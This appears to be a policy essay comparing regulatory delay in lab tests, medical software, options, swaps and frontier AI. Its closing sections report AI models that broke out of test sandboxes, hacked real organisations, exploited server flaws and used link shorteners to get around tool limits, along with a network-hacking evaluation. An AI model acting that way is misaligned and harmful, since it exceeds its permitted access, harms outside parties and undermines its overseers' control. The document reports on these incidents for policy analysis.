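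The FDA also had a respectable textual argument. Its reply brief argued that a "test system", the combination of reagents and instruments that produces a result, is a device in the ordinary sense, and that FDA oversight was compatible with CLIA. Under Jordan's reading, oddly, the FDA must review a kit but not an identical test that a laboratory assembles from the same parts. Another judge might have decided differently, but the government chose not to appeal, as Levenson (2025) reports, so no appeals court will rule on the question in this case. In September 2025 the FDA deleted the ten words.

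If the FDA had enforced the law in 1980, a laboratory could have made the same argument about the word "device" in court, and might well have won. Non-enforcement therefore probably did not cause the FDA to lose its power, but it did keep everyone from finding out whether the power existed, because a laboratory has little to sue over while the agency leaves it alone. If the FDA had lost in 1980, Congress would have known that it needed to pass a law, when there were few large testing companies to oppose one.

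The delay may also have hurt the FDA through a legal change unrelated to the industry. From 1984, judges were supposed to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright* in June 2024, less than eight weeks after the FDA published its rule. An earlier rule would have been reviewed under the standard more favorable to the agency, although deference would not have helped if the judge found the statute clear.

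Entrenchment is easier to see in the rule than in the judgment. The FDA's 2023 proposal would have applied to tests already in use, but the final rule exempted them from advance review and most quality requirements because the FDA feared that patients would lose tests they depended on. Laboratories and doctors had come to rely on non-enforcement, much as swaps traders had relied on contracts that a new rule threatened to disrupt. The FDA's central estimate of annual benefits fell from $31.4 billion for the proposal to $3.5 billion for the final rule, partly because of the exemption for existing tests, and its estimate of the costs fell from $5.9 billion to $1.3 billion.

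The rule was easy to undo. It lasted less than eleven months, and Jordan ruled five weeks before its first requirements, which included reporting harmful errors, were due to take effect. So it produced no evidence about whether it would have worked.

### Whether warnings are better than rules

An agency that isn't ready to write a rule can still tell an industry what it expects. Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia University, defends this practice in *Agency Threats* (Wu, 2011). By threats he means warning letters, official speeches and private meetings in which an agency signals that it may act. He thinks they suit an industry whose technology or business model is new, because a formal rule would write a guess into law for a long time, and doing nothing would give up public oversight during what may be the industry's formative years. A warning takes little effort and is easy to change. Wu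 limits the argument to periods of "high uncertainty" and finds threats much harder to justify once an industry is stable.

His main example is a 2004 speech in which Michael Powell, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), told internet providers to let customers use whatever applications they liked. A year later, the FCC investigated a small telephone company, Madison River, for allegedly blocking internet calls. The company paid $15,000 without admitting wrongdoing.

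Brito (2014), in *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law*, objects that an agency that lacks facts can get them by opening an inquiry or holding hearings, without threatening anyone. This seems right, and the FDA could have done either for laboratory tests at any time since 1976. Brito also points out that a company may obey a threat the agency has no legal power to carry out. Madison River, for example, did not think it was worth the trouble to fight the FCC in court. When the FCC tried to enforce its internet principles against Comcast, a much larger firm, Comcast went to court and won in 2010.

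Nathan Cortez, a law professor at Southern Methodist University, makes a different criticism in *Regulating Disruptive Innovation* (Cortez, 2014). He accepts that warnings may be useful for a while, but argues that they tend to become weak defaults that an agency abandons only after a disaster. His evidence comes from the FDA, but it concerns computer software rather than laboratory tests.

### The draft policy on medical software

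Between 1985 and 1987, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients in the United States and Canada up to 100 times the intended dose. *The Mobile Health Revolution?* (Cortez, 2014) describes how the manufacturer had removed the hardware safeguards of earlier models and relied on software, which could fail if the operator typed too fast. The screen showed messages such as "MALFUNCTION 54" that the manual did not explain, and operators saw so many that they learned to continue treatment. When patients said they had been burned, staff told them it was impossible.

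The FDA published a draft software policy in 1987 and revised it in 1989. The agency promised the least regulation consistent with safety, and the draft generally exempted programs that left time for "competent human intervention", meaning that a doctor or nurse could check the advice before acting on it. The FDA never finalised the draft and withdrew it in 2005, later explaining that medical software had become too varied for a single policy. Lawyers kept using the withdrawn draft to advise clients because they had no other guidance.

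This is good evidence that a provisional policy can last far longer than anyone intended. In 1987 the FDA could say it knew too little to write a general rule for software, but by 2005 it said the amount of software had become too large for one.

Cortez also links the weak policy to later injuries. He cites a *New York Times* investigation that found 621 radiation errors in New York State between 2001 and 2008. In one case, a machine overdosed a breast cancer patient in 27 sessions while its screen showed that a beam-shaping part was missing. The case is disturbingly similar to the Therac-25, but the evidence connecting the errors to the draft policy is weak. In 50 of them, patients received radiation meant for someone else, which can happen even when the software works perfectly. Radiation machines also needed FDA clearance throughout, as the Therac-25 had, and from 1996 a binding regulation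 set standards for how manufacturers design devices, including their software. Nobody has shown how many of the 621 errors a firmer software rule would have prevented.

Industry lawyers remember the period differently. FDA Law Blog's *When It Comes to Software as a Medical Device (SaMD), FDA Acknowledges* (2017) says that early medical software "fared reasonably well" under the draft. These lawyers' clients benefited from light regulation, but a lot of useful software did reach hospitals in those years. In 2016, Congress adopted something like the draft's main idea when it exempted certain programs that advise doctors, provided the doctor can independently review the reasons for the advice. Cortez doubts that this condition offers much protection, because people tend to trust a computer even when they suspect it is wrong.

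Cortez would let an agency begin with warnings if it soon replaced them with something binding, and he suggests rules with time limits for agencies that fear acting too early. His model is the FCC, which turned its internet principles into a formal rule in 2010, but a court struck down most of that rule in 2014. The FCC then adopted a stronger version, repealed it and adopted it again, and another court struck it down in January 2025. Still, the FCC learned within a few years that its legal authority was in doubt, whereas the FDA did not learn the same about laboratory tests until 2025.

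The FDA eventually experimented with how it regulates software. Cortez's *Digital Health and Regulatory Experimentation at the FDA* describes a pilot programme, begun in 2017, that would have reviewed a company's general competence instead of each of its products. The FDA ended the pilot in 2022 and concluded that it could not adopt such a system unless Congress passed a new law.

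## Stock options and swaps: a supervised trial and an unregulated market

American regulators treated swaps, a kind of private financial contract, much as the FDA treated laboratory tests, which it left alone for decades without counting them. They were far more careful with stock options. When exchange trading in options began in 1973, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ran it as a pilot, and after four years it halted the market's expansion to investigate. The comparison is imperfect, because options traded on a handful of exchanges while banks and companies arranged swaps privately. But both markets grew quickly, and regulators were much more successful at slowing and correcting the options market, which they had supervised from the start.

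### Options, swaps and clearing

Options and swaps are derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as a share price, an interest rate or the price of oil. An option gives its buyer the right, but not the obligation, to buy (a call) or sell (a put) something at a fixed price within a set period. The buyer of a stock option pays a fee, usually a small fraction of the share's price, so a speculator can gain a lot with little money, or lose the whole fee.

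In a swap, two parties agree to make payments to each other for some years. Suppose a company has borrowed $10 million at a variable interest rate and worries that rates will rise. It agrees to pay a bank a fixed 5 percent a year on $10 million for five years, and the bank agrees to pay it the variable rate. If the variable rate rises to 7 percent, the bank owes the company the difference, 2 percent of $10 million, or $200,000 a year. The $10 million is the swap's notional value. The two sides use it only to calculate the payments, and neither hands it over. If the bank fails with four years left and rates stay at 7 percent, the company loses about $800,000 in expected payments. Notional value is the usual measure of the size of a derivatives market, but it greatly overstates what people could lose.

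Central clearing reduces the company's risk if the bank fails. A clearing house steps between the two sides, so the company has a claim on the clearing house instead of the bank. The clearing house collects collateral from both sides as prices move and records every contract it clears. It also concentrates risk, because its failure would hurt everyone who used it. Exchanges clear all their options, but until the 2010s most swaps were not centrally cleared.

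### A pilot with sixteen stocks

The Chicago Board of Trade, a commodities exchange, proposed an options exchange in 1968. The SEC feared that options would blur the line between investing and gambling and make share prices less stable, according to Lezaun and Millo. After several years of negotiation, the SEC let the new Chicago Board Options Exchange open as a pilot in April 1973, with call options on only 16 stocks. Lezaun and Millo compare this pilot with the British crop trials.

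The exchange had to get the SEC's approval before changing almost anything, from its trading hours to where its staff stood on the floor. It objected that this made the pilot a poor test, because a normal market would not have to wait for permission. The complaint was reasonable, but the test was realistic in other respects because members of the public were trading with their own money.

The exchange also kept good records from the start. By the next day it could identify the brokers, time, price and type of account for each trade. According to the SEC Historical Society, exchange officials used these records in 1975 to uncover "tape racing", in which options traders traded on New York Stock Exchange share prices before the public had seen them. A year later the exchange found that one firm's specialist had been paying kickbacks to another trader.

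Growth soon outran the limits. The figures below come from the official study of the options markets by the SEC (1978).

| Measure | 1973 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanges trading options | 1 | 5 (1977) |
| Stocks with call options | 16 | 219 (mid-1977) |
| Shares covered by options traded, as a share of New York Stock Exchange volume | 2.6% | Almost 75% (first half of 1978) |

The last row has the same weakness as notional value, since it counts the shares that options covered. In early 1978, the money people paid for options was only 8.2 percent of the value of shares traded. Limiting the number of stocks also contained the market less than one might expect. If the Chicago exchange had added no stocks after 1973, its volume would still have grown about eightfold by the end of 1977.

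Consultants working for the exchange studied the pilot's first nine months and found little effect on the stock market. They also found that the first 16 stocks had become less volatile once options on them began trading. With a few more years of data, other researchers attributed most of that improvement to the market cycle. By 1977 the volatility of stocks with options was about the same as at the beginning of the decade, and newer studies had found small effects on share prices around option expiration dates. If the SEC had ended the pilot after nine months, it would have credited options with a benefit they probably did not have.

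### The freeze and the official study

In July 1977 the SEC asked the exchanges to stop expanding, and in October it opened a formal inquiry. Existing options kept trading, but the exchanges could not add new ones. Brokers had earned $367 million in commissions on options in 1976, about a tenth of their securities commissions, so the industry had a good deal to lose. The SEC called the freeze voluntary, but the exchanges had little choice because they needed its approval to expand.

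The inquiry found that four of the five options exchanges, including Chicago, had detailed records of each trade by the next day. The fifth, the American Stock Exchange, could not routinely identify the brokers in each options trade and had to reconstruct suspicious trading by hand from paper slips. The New York Stock Exchange could not routinely identify the participants in each of its stock trades either. The pilot therefore exposed a gap in the records of a much older market, which the SEC had overseen since the 1930s.

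Brokers had also encouraged members of the public to buy options that did not suit them. Two years later, in the speech *Regulation and Expansion of Options Markets*, SEC commissioner John Evans (1980) described customers who could not understand their account statements, which let sales staff mislead them about whether they were making money. Several firms recorded commissions on their own copies of the statements, but very few included them on customers' copies.

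In February 1979 the SEC (1979) announced which of the study's recommendations the industry would have to carry out before the market could expand again. It lifted the freeze on 26 March 1980, after 32 months. The exchanges then picked 60 more stocks, and the SEC set up an office to inspect how well they policed their members. By September Evans was ready to relax some of the original rules, including the limit on how many contracts one investor could hold. The study had also recommended a central register of customer complaints, but two of the industry's self-regulatory bodies each refused to let the other run it.

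The pilot gave better evidence about whether the SEC could supervise the options market than about whether the country needed one. Lezaun and Millo point out that it had no control group, and nobody measured what investors lost by being unable to buy new options during the freeze. But the SEC did learn that the market was growing faster than anyone could monitor it, and it still had the power to respond.

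Another commissioner, Stephen Friedman, thought regulators usually behaved differently. In *Revolutionary Change in the Financial Markets* (1980), he said that "the regulatory system tends to permit what the markets develop" unless there are serious abuses, but that regulators and Congress act quickly once they perceive a danger to the financial system. His description fits the next thirty years of swaps well.

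### How swaps escaped classification

Swaps became popular in the 1980s under a law that might have made them illegal. The Commodity Exchange Act required futures (agreements to buy or sell something later at a price fixed now) to trade on regulated exchanges. In 1974 Congress extended the law from farm products to almost everything, including interest rates, and created the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) to enforce it. But Congress did not define a futures contract. If a court decided that a swap was one, the swap would be illegal because it was not traded on an exchange, and the losing side might not have to pay.

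A 1992 law let the CFTC exempt contracts from most of the Act without deciding whether they were futures. In January 1993 the agency exempted swaps between banks, large companies and other sophisticated parties, including swaps made as far back as 1974. The bans on fraud and manipulation still applied.

A swap qualified only if the parties negotiated it individually and took each other's creditworthiness into account. These conditions kept swaps distinct from exchange-traded futures. They also excluded swaps that went through a clearing house, so a rule meant to protect private contracts discouraged clearing, which would have made those contracts safer.

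### A warning without a crisis

In May 1994 the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), which investigates for Congress, published a study of derivatives. GAO (1994) put the world total at no less than $12.1 trillion in notional value at the end of 1992. Fifteen extensively linked dealers handled much of the American business in privately negotiated derivatives. The sudden failure of one could endanger the others, and taxpayers might have to pay for a rescue. The GAO also noted that insurance companies' derivatives affiliates had no federal oversight, while regulators could examine banks that did the same work.

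The GAO had found a serious weakness by sending questionnaires, visiting dealers and reading regulators' files, so finding this part of the danger did not require learning by doing. It recommended that Congress regulate the financial safety of all the major dealers. It also recommended a measure that required only information, a central record, built by the agencies, of how much the dealers stood to lose if their trading partners failed.

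The web page for GAO's *Financial Derivatives* (1994) lists both recommendations as "Not Implemented". The agencies improved their separate data collection, but said they shared information informally when they needed it and a central record would be unnecessarily expensive. Six securities firms had agreed to a voluntary scheme, and Congress no longer saw regulating the dealers as urgent "in the absence of any major market catastrophe".

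### The CFTC asks questions

Brooksley Born became chair of the CFTC in 1996. On 7 May 1998 the agency published *Over-the-Counter Derivatives*, a request for comments with a long list of numbered questions about swaps and related products. It said it had "no preconceived result in mind" and was as open to loosening its exemptions as to tightening them. Any added restriction would apply only to new contracts, and the existing exemptions would stay in force in the meantime.

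The CFTC asked some very basic questions, including how traders learned the prices of swaps, how much of the market was hedging and how much was speculation, and whether anyone could use swaps to manipulate commodity prices. It had studied the market in 1993 and concluded that no fundamental change was necessary. Five years later it was relying on an industry survey for the size of the market. The main types of contract had reached $28.7 trillion in notional value, about two and a half times the figure at the end of 1994.

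A 1997 GAO report had also identified 360 substantial losses by users of derivatives, many involving complaints about how dealers had sold the products. In her testimony to Congress, *The Over-the-Counter Derivatives Market*, Born (1998) cited Orange County in California, which went bankrupt after losses on derivatives and recovered $400 million from Merrill Lynch.

Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin, Federal Reserve Chairman Alan Greenspan and SEC Chairman Arthur Levitt objected the same day, expressing "grave concerns" in a joint statement (Treasury Department, 1998). In June the three asked Congress to stop the CFTC from placing new restrictions on swaps while a group of regulators studied the market for up to a year.

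### Why a question could unsettle a contract

John Hawke, a Treasury under secretary, gave the fullest version of the "legal certainty" argument. The CFTC had authority over swaps only if they were futures or commodity options, so by asking which rules swaps needed, it implied that many of them were futures. This was tolerable for most swaps, which the agency could exempt, but Congress had not let it exempt futures on individual company shares and most other private securities. If swaps on those securities were futures, they were illegal and the CFTC could not make them legal.

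Suppose the bank in the earlier example had arranged a swap on a company's shares and covered its risk with an opposite swap with another dealer. If the customer lost money and persuaded a court that the swap was void, the bank would still owe the other dealer. Hawke said that, with trillions of dollars in linked contracts, fear that people would not honour their obligations could spread through the financial system. Dealers might also move their business to London.

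The reasoning was sound within its limits, but Hawke's evidence that harm had already occurred was weaker. It consisted mostly of reports from market participants that some dealers were pulling back and that a software company had chosen to set up in Britain. Born replied that the agency had formed no view on new rules, "tentative or otherwise", and that existing exemptions still protected the contracts that complied with them. She also pointed out that the SEC and a Treasury agency had recently proposed their own derivatives rules.

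The argument also justified only a narrower law than its proponents wanted. Congress could have passed a short law declaring existing swaps enforceable and let the CFTC continue its inquiry into future ones. The proposed bill instead barred the agency from acting on what it might learn. Born objected that the ban would apply even in emergencies.

The delay in regulating swaps had made it dangerous to ask whether they were futures. In 1985, a court ruling on this would have upset a small market. By 1998, so many contracts depended on leaving the matter open that even an inquiry seemed risky. This lock-in was unusual because it made the practice hard to examine as well as hard to change.

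Greenspan's objection went further, since he thought there was nothing for the CFTC to fix. In *The Commodity Exchange Act and OTC derivatives* (Greenspan, 1998), he told a Senate committee that nobody could corner the market in interest rates as speculators had once tried to corner wheat, and that professional traders could judge each other's credit. He called regulation of private deals between professionals "unnecessary", apart from the supervision of banks and securities dealers. Yet he also said that no widespread fall in prices had tested traders' risk management since 1994, and that losses would "mushroom" in the next big downturn. In May he had said that nobody would know how vulnerable the structure was "until we have it really tested". This was an argument for learning by doing, in the sense used earlier, with a financial crisis as the experiment.

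### A near-failure, a stay and a statute

The near-failure of Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), a Connecticut hedge fund, provided a smaller test within two months. LTCM had borrowed heavily to bet that price gaps between similar securities would narrow. At the start of 1998 it had less than $5 billion of its own capital. By August it had about $125 billion of assets, and derivatives with a notional value of more than $1.4 trillion. Russia defaulted that month, the gaps widened and the fund lost most of its capital. Each bank knew only its own dealings with LTCM, not the fund's total position. In September the Federal Reserve Bank of New York brought the creditors together, and 14 firms put in about $3.6 billion to take the fund over.

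The GAO had described almost exactly this kind of event four years earlier. Yet in October 1998 Congress barred the CFTC from adopting new rules on swaps until the end of March 1999. Born left in 1999, and that November the regulators' working group, including her successor, recommended excluding most swaps between sophisticated parties from the Commodity Exchange Act. At a U.S. Senate hearing on the group's report, a senator cited both LTCM's near-collapse and the CFTC's questions as reasons to seek more certainty. LTCM's near-collapse apparently did not lead to new rules because the rescue used private money and markets recovered.

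The Commodity Futures Modernization Act, passed in December 2000, excluded most swaps between large or sophisticated parties from the CFTC's authority and overrode state gambling laws that might have applied to them. It settled the doubt about existing contracts. It also removed obstacles to clearing, which was a real improvement. But it prohibited the SEC from requiring, as a precaution against fraud, that firms keep records or file reports on swaps on securities.

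### What grew after 2000, and what AIG had sold

The Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, surveys the market for privately negotiated derivatives.

| Worldwide, in trillions of dollars | End of 2000 | June 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Notional value | 95 | 673 |
| Gross market value | 3.2 | 20.3 |

Gross market value is what it would cost to replace all the contracts at current prices, before offsetting what the same two parties owe each other. It was about 3 percent of notional value on both dates, so the market had grown about sevenfold by either measure. Most of the market was interest rate swaps, which caused few problems in 2008.

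Credit default swaps were a smaller part of the market but grew faster, from about $6 trillion in notional value at the end of 2004 to $58 trillion three years later. The seller of a credit default swap receives a regular fee and promises to compensate the buyer if a borrower or a security defaults. This resembles insurance, but sellers did not have to hold reserves as insurers do.

A subsidiary of the insurance group AIG had sold such protection on about $79 billion of securities backed largely by home loans, many of them to borrowers with poor credit. It had neither hedged most of this risk nor set money aside for it. The contracts required AIG to hand over collateral if the securities lost value or if AIG's own credit rating fell, and both happened. On 16 September 2008, a day after the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, the Federal Reserve agreed to lend AIG $85 billion.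 The government's total commitment eventually reached about $182 billion, and AIG reported a loss of $99 billion for 2008. The government later recovered its money with a profit, but it had taken a substantial risk.

AIG is the best evidence that the GAO's 1994 warning about insurers' affiliates was right, but the group did have a federal supervisor. Because AIG owned a savings bank, the Office of Thrift Supervision was responsible for the whole group by 2008. The agency had the authority to ask about the swaps but failed to grasp how dangerous they were. AIG also lost billions on mortgage securities it had bought with cash from lending out its insurers' investments, and no swaps rule would have prevented those losses.

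### What regulators could not see

In September 2008 no regulator could look up who owed what to whom. The Treasury and the Federal Reserve had to guess which firms would fail if AIG did, and they decided within days to rescue it.

Lehman's bankruptcy shows how far the guesses could be off. Traders talked of as much as $400 billion in credit default swaps on Lehman's debt. When the contracts settled in October, an industry-owned record-keeping company reported that it had recorded $72 billion of them and that, after offsetting, only $5.2 billion changed hands. A central record would have shown in advance that this danger was far smaller than people feared, and it might also have shown that the danger from AIG was larger.

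The same bankruptcy supplied the strongest evidence for clearing. LCH.Clearnet in London had cleared interest rate swaps since 1999, carrying out a plan Greenspan had mentioned in his testimony. Lehman's portfolio there had a notional value of about $9 trillion. LCH.Clearnet hedged the contracts and auctioned them to other members within a few weeks, using about a third of the collateral Lehman had posted, and no other member lost money. This evidence supports the case for waiting, since it came from a voluntary arrangement and no regulator could have had it in 1998. But it came from simple, standard swaps, and AIG's contracts were so specialised that a clearing house would probably have refused them.

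### The reforms of 2010

Congress reversed much of the 2000 law in July 2010, in Title VII of the Dodd-Frank Act. The new law required clearing for the standardised swaps that regulators selected, and trading on open platforms for many of those. Dealers had to register and follow capital rules, and every swap had to be reported to a central repository. The GAO had asked for something close to this reporting requirement 16 years earlier.

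Reform was still possible despite the industry's entrenchment. The swaps market was several times larger than in 2000, and its dealers were among the most powerful firms in the world. But it took the worst financial crisis since the 1930s to overcome them, which supports Friedman's observation about what makes Congress act. Financial rules have often followed crises. Whitehead (2012), in *The Goldilocks Approach*, warns that such rules can push risk to unexpected places, and recommends introducing them in stages so that regulators can adjust them. The CFTC did phase in its clearing requirement during 2013, starting with the most active traders.

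The CFTC estimates that clearing houses handled about 15 percent of outstanding swaps by notional value in 2007 and about 75 percent in 2015. The Bank for International Settlements found that 55 percent of credit default swaps were centrally cleared at the end of 2017. A higher clearing rate does not by itself prove that the system is safer, because more now depends on a few clearing houses. The clearing houses survived the market turmoil of March 2020, but their sudden demands for collateral added to the strain on other firms.

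The reporting rule worked badly at first. In March 2013 CFTC commissioner Scott O'Malia said that firms were filing the same information in so many different formats that the agency's programs crashed when loading it. He doubted that staff could have used the data to find the "London Whale", a JPMorgan trader whose huge positions had cost the bank about $6 billion the year before. The CFTC adopted common technical standards in 2020, and they took effect in December 2022.

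An agency can discover such problems only by making firms report. If regulators had accepted the GAO's recommendation in 1994, they would have had about ten years to fix the data before the market for credit default swaps grew rapidly. Regulators in the 1990s may have been right that a good central record would be expensive, but delaying it did not avoid the expense.

In December 2014, Congress repealed most of a provision in the 2010 law that would have made banks move many of their swaps into separate affiliates. The provision had not yet fully taken effect. Critics complained that bank lobbyists had written the repeal. The industry was able to get a rule it disliked removed within five years, whereas removing the 2000 law, which it liked, had taken ten years and a financial crisis.

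### Did the lack of rules cause the crisis?

Congress created the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission to investigate the causes of the financial crisis, and its ten members split. In January 2011, the six appointed by Democrats concluded that derivatives had "contributed significantly" to the crisis and called the 2000 law a key turning point leading to it. They argued that credit default swaps made risky mortgage securities easier to sell, that other derivatives let investors bet on the same bad mortgages many times over, and that doubts about who owed what spread panic in 2008.

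The four Republican appointees dissented in two statements. Keith Hennessey, Douglas Holtz-Eakin and Bill Thomas thought it too simple to blame a lack of regulation, because housing bubbles had also appeared in European countries with different rules. They put more weight on abundant cheap credit worldwide and on large firms that had all made the same bad bet on housing. Peter Wallison blamed American housing policy. He argued that AIG was the only company known to have failed because of its credit default swaps, and that the inquiry had found no good evidence that links through swaps caused other firms to fail.

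The dissenters are probably right that housing would have crashed even without credit default swaps. Lenders had already made the bad loans, and Lehman failed mainly because of property and short-term borrowing. The dissenters are less convincing on the panic, since AIG was large enough by itself to force one of the biggest rescues in American history. Officials did not dare let it fail, partly because they knew so little about its contracts.

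It is also hard to know what the CFTC would have done if Congress had left it alone in 1998, because it had proposed no rules. Credit default swaps were still a tiny market, and AIG wrote most of its worst contracts years later, so a rule from 1999 might have missed them. A narrower but stronger criticism of the 2000 law is that it made the new product harder for the agencies to notice and respond to, when they knew the market had not yet been through a severe downturn.

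### Sports contracts, a new test

American exchanges are again testing the boundary between derivatives and gambling. An event contract typically pays $1 if a specified event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Kalshi, an exchange supervised by the CFTC, began listing contracts on the results of sports matches in January 2025, and other federally regulated exchanges offer them too. An exchange can list a new contract by certifying that it complies with the law, whereas the Chicago options exchange had to wait for approval. Dodd-Frank lets the CFTC prohibit event contracts that involve gaming if they are against the public interest, but the CFTC has allowed the sports contracts to trade. In February 2026 it withdrew a 2024 proposal that would have banned them.

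Many states regard the contracts as unlicensed sports betting. The exchanges say the contracts are swaps, which would put them under the CFTC's exclusive authority. A federal judge in New Jersey sided with Kalshi in April 2025, and an appeals court upheld that decision a year later. Federal judges in Maryland and Nevada ruled for their states in 2025. The contracts are therefore sold under federal supervision, but their status under state law depends on the court.

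The CFTC can see every trade, which it could not do with swaps in 1998. It can use trading records to detect manipulation and large losses, but not to tell whether a customer is borrowing to gamble, which is one of the harms that state betting rules try to prevent. The exchanges are also signing up customers and partners who will have reason to object if a court rules for the states.

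## Frontier AI from 2023 to 2026: what waiting revealed and what became settled

Congress stopped the CFTC from regulating swaps before the agency had proposed a rule, whereas California's legislature passed a frontier AI bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. The bill would have put binding safety duties on the developers of the most capable models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He signed a weaker law on 29 September 2025. Researchers have learned a great deal about these models since the veto, mostly from tests, but the public can check only part of what they learned.

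### What SB 1047 would have required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and more than $100 million to train. It targeted "critical harms", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage.

Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, build a way to shut it down and write a safety protocol. It would have had to publish the protocol with trade secrets removed and show the state's attorney general the full text on request. Before release, it would have had to test whether the model could cause critical harm and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. Annual outside audits would have started in 2026. The developer would have had to report safety incidents within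 72 hours of learning of them.

Most of this was a duty to provide information. The main restriction was a ban on releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for a repeat violation. If that computing cost $100 million, the maximum penalty would be $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a repeat.

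### The governor's reasons

Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the threshold. He wrote that a law covering only the most expensive models could give people a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. It would also apply strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, even if nobody used it in a risky setting.

The bill had strong opponents in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*). Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, had complained of a history of "waiting for harms to happen" (Engadget, *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*). Newsom said he agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, but he wanted a rule based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do. His veto was therefore a conditional delay, much like the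 Clinton administration's on privacy. He set no date and did not say what evidence would be enough.

Newsom did arrange for some of this evidence. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that his administration had enlisted outside experts. Their June 2025 report recommended more transparency, outside assessment of risks and a system for reporting incidents. The federal government lost a source of evidence in January 2025, when President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order, which had required developers of the largest models to give the government their safety test results.

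### Five kinds of evidence

The table lists the main evidence from 2026, how it arose and who could see it.

| Evidence | How it arose | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| UK test of hacking ability | Testing, on a model the developer supplied before release | The public, in a detailed report |
| METR's study of progress at Anthropic | Company records and interviews, by agreement | METR saw the records; the public saw the conclusions and part of the evidence |
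| Anthropic's reports of unintended actions | Testing and internal use | Anthropic holds the transcripts; the public got summaries |
| Attacks by people using AI | Real use | Victims and security agencies; the public got warnings |
| Breach reports in Japan | A general legal duty | The privacy regulator; the public saw totals |

None of the first three depended on a law about AI.

### A hacking test that lasted one round

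The UK AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, builds simulated company networks and tests whether models can break into them. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended simulated network. The institute then built a harder network, Zero Energy, with better security and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that both OpenAI models got in every time they completed a run.

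*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs (Constantin, 2026). Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A true success rate of about 80 percent could still plausibly produce 12 successes in 12 runs, but even that rate is high enough to be a concern when an attack costs $168.

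The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains. The result is good evidence of what the model could do if somebody stole it or got around the safeguards, but it doesn't show what a member of the public could do with the released product.

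Lab tests provided evidence about this kind of harm before the technology was in wide use. OpenAI had already found much the same in its own tests. Fortune (2026) reported that in September OpenAI limited the release of Astra under its own safety policy after the model discovered and used two previously unknown software flaws. Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that people can learn about misuse without adopting a technology looks reasonable here.

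The weakness of this testing is that it is slow. The institute spent five months building Zero Energy, and the models beat it on first use, so the institute now needs a harder test to measure the next improvement. It tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, OpenAI launched the model soon afterwards, and the result became public on 1 December.

### Accidents inside the laboratory

The economic models in an earlier section treat laboratory tests as harmless, but some tests in 2026 were not. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access switched on. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute published its own account in August and paused its most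 dangerous cyber tests. By October it had tightened internet access, begun watching the tests as they ran and resumed most of its work, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

Anthropic had a similar problem with an outside partner's tests. Claude models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet, and they got into other organisations' systems. Anthropic found three such incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that this search missed some transcripts, which staff came across in August while assembling material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. One of them recorded a fourth incident, from January. Nobody seems to have hidden it, but the evidence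 had been in the company's files for seven months before an outsider's request led someone to look. Anthropic then scanned some 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

In October Anthropic published a further report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified the agencies, but did not name the organisations, partly at their request. It called the real-world impact minimal, which may well be right, but outsiders have only the company's description to go on.

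Other developers had accidents too. LawAI (2026), a legal research institute, reports that in July OpenAI agents escaped from their test environment and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR carried out a brief independent investigation of the incident. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI concluded that voluntary reports had "proven insufficient" and called for mandatory incident reporting.

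California already had mandatory reporting by then under SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025. But that law covers a narrow set of events, including a loss of control that kills or injures somebody, a catastrophe, and a model deceiving its own developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Most of the accidents of 2026 probably fell outside it. SB 1047 would have covered any incident in which a model acted "other than at the request of a user", provided that this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Lawyers could dispute whether a wrongly submitted form meets that condition. Under either text, the reporting period begins when the developer learns of the incident, so the January break-in would have gone unreported until August.

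### The evidence METR could not publish

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked on the study for eleven weeks. They held around fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and AI use. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models.

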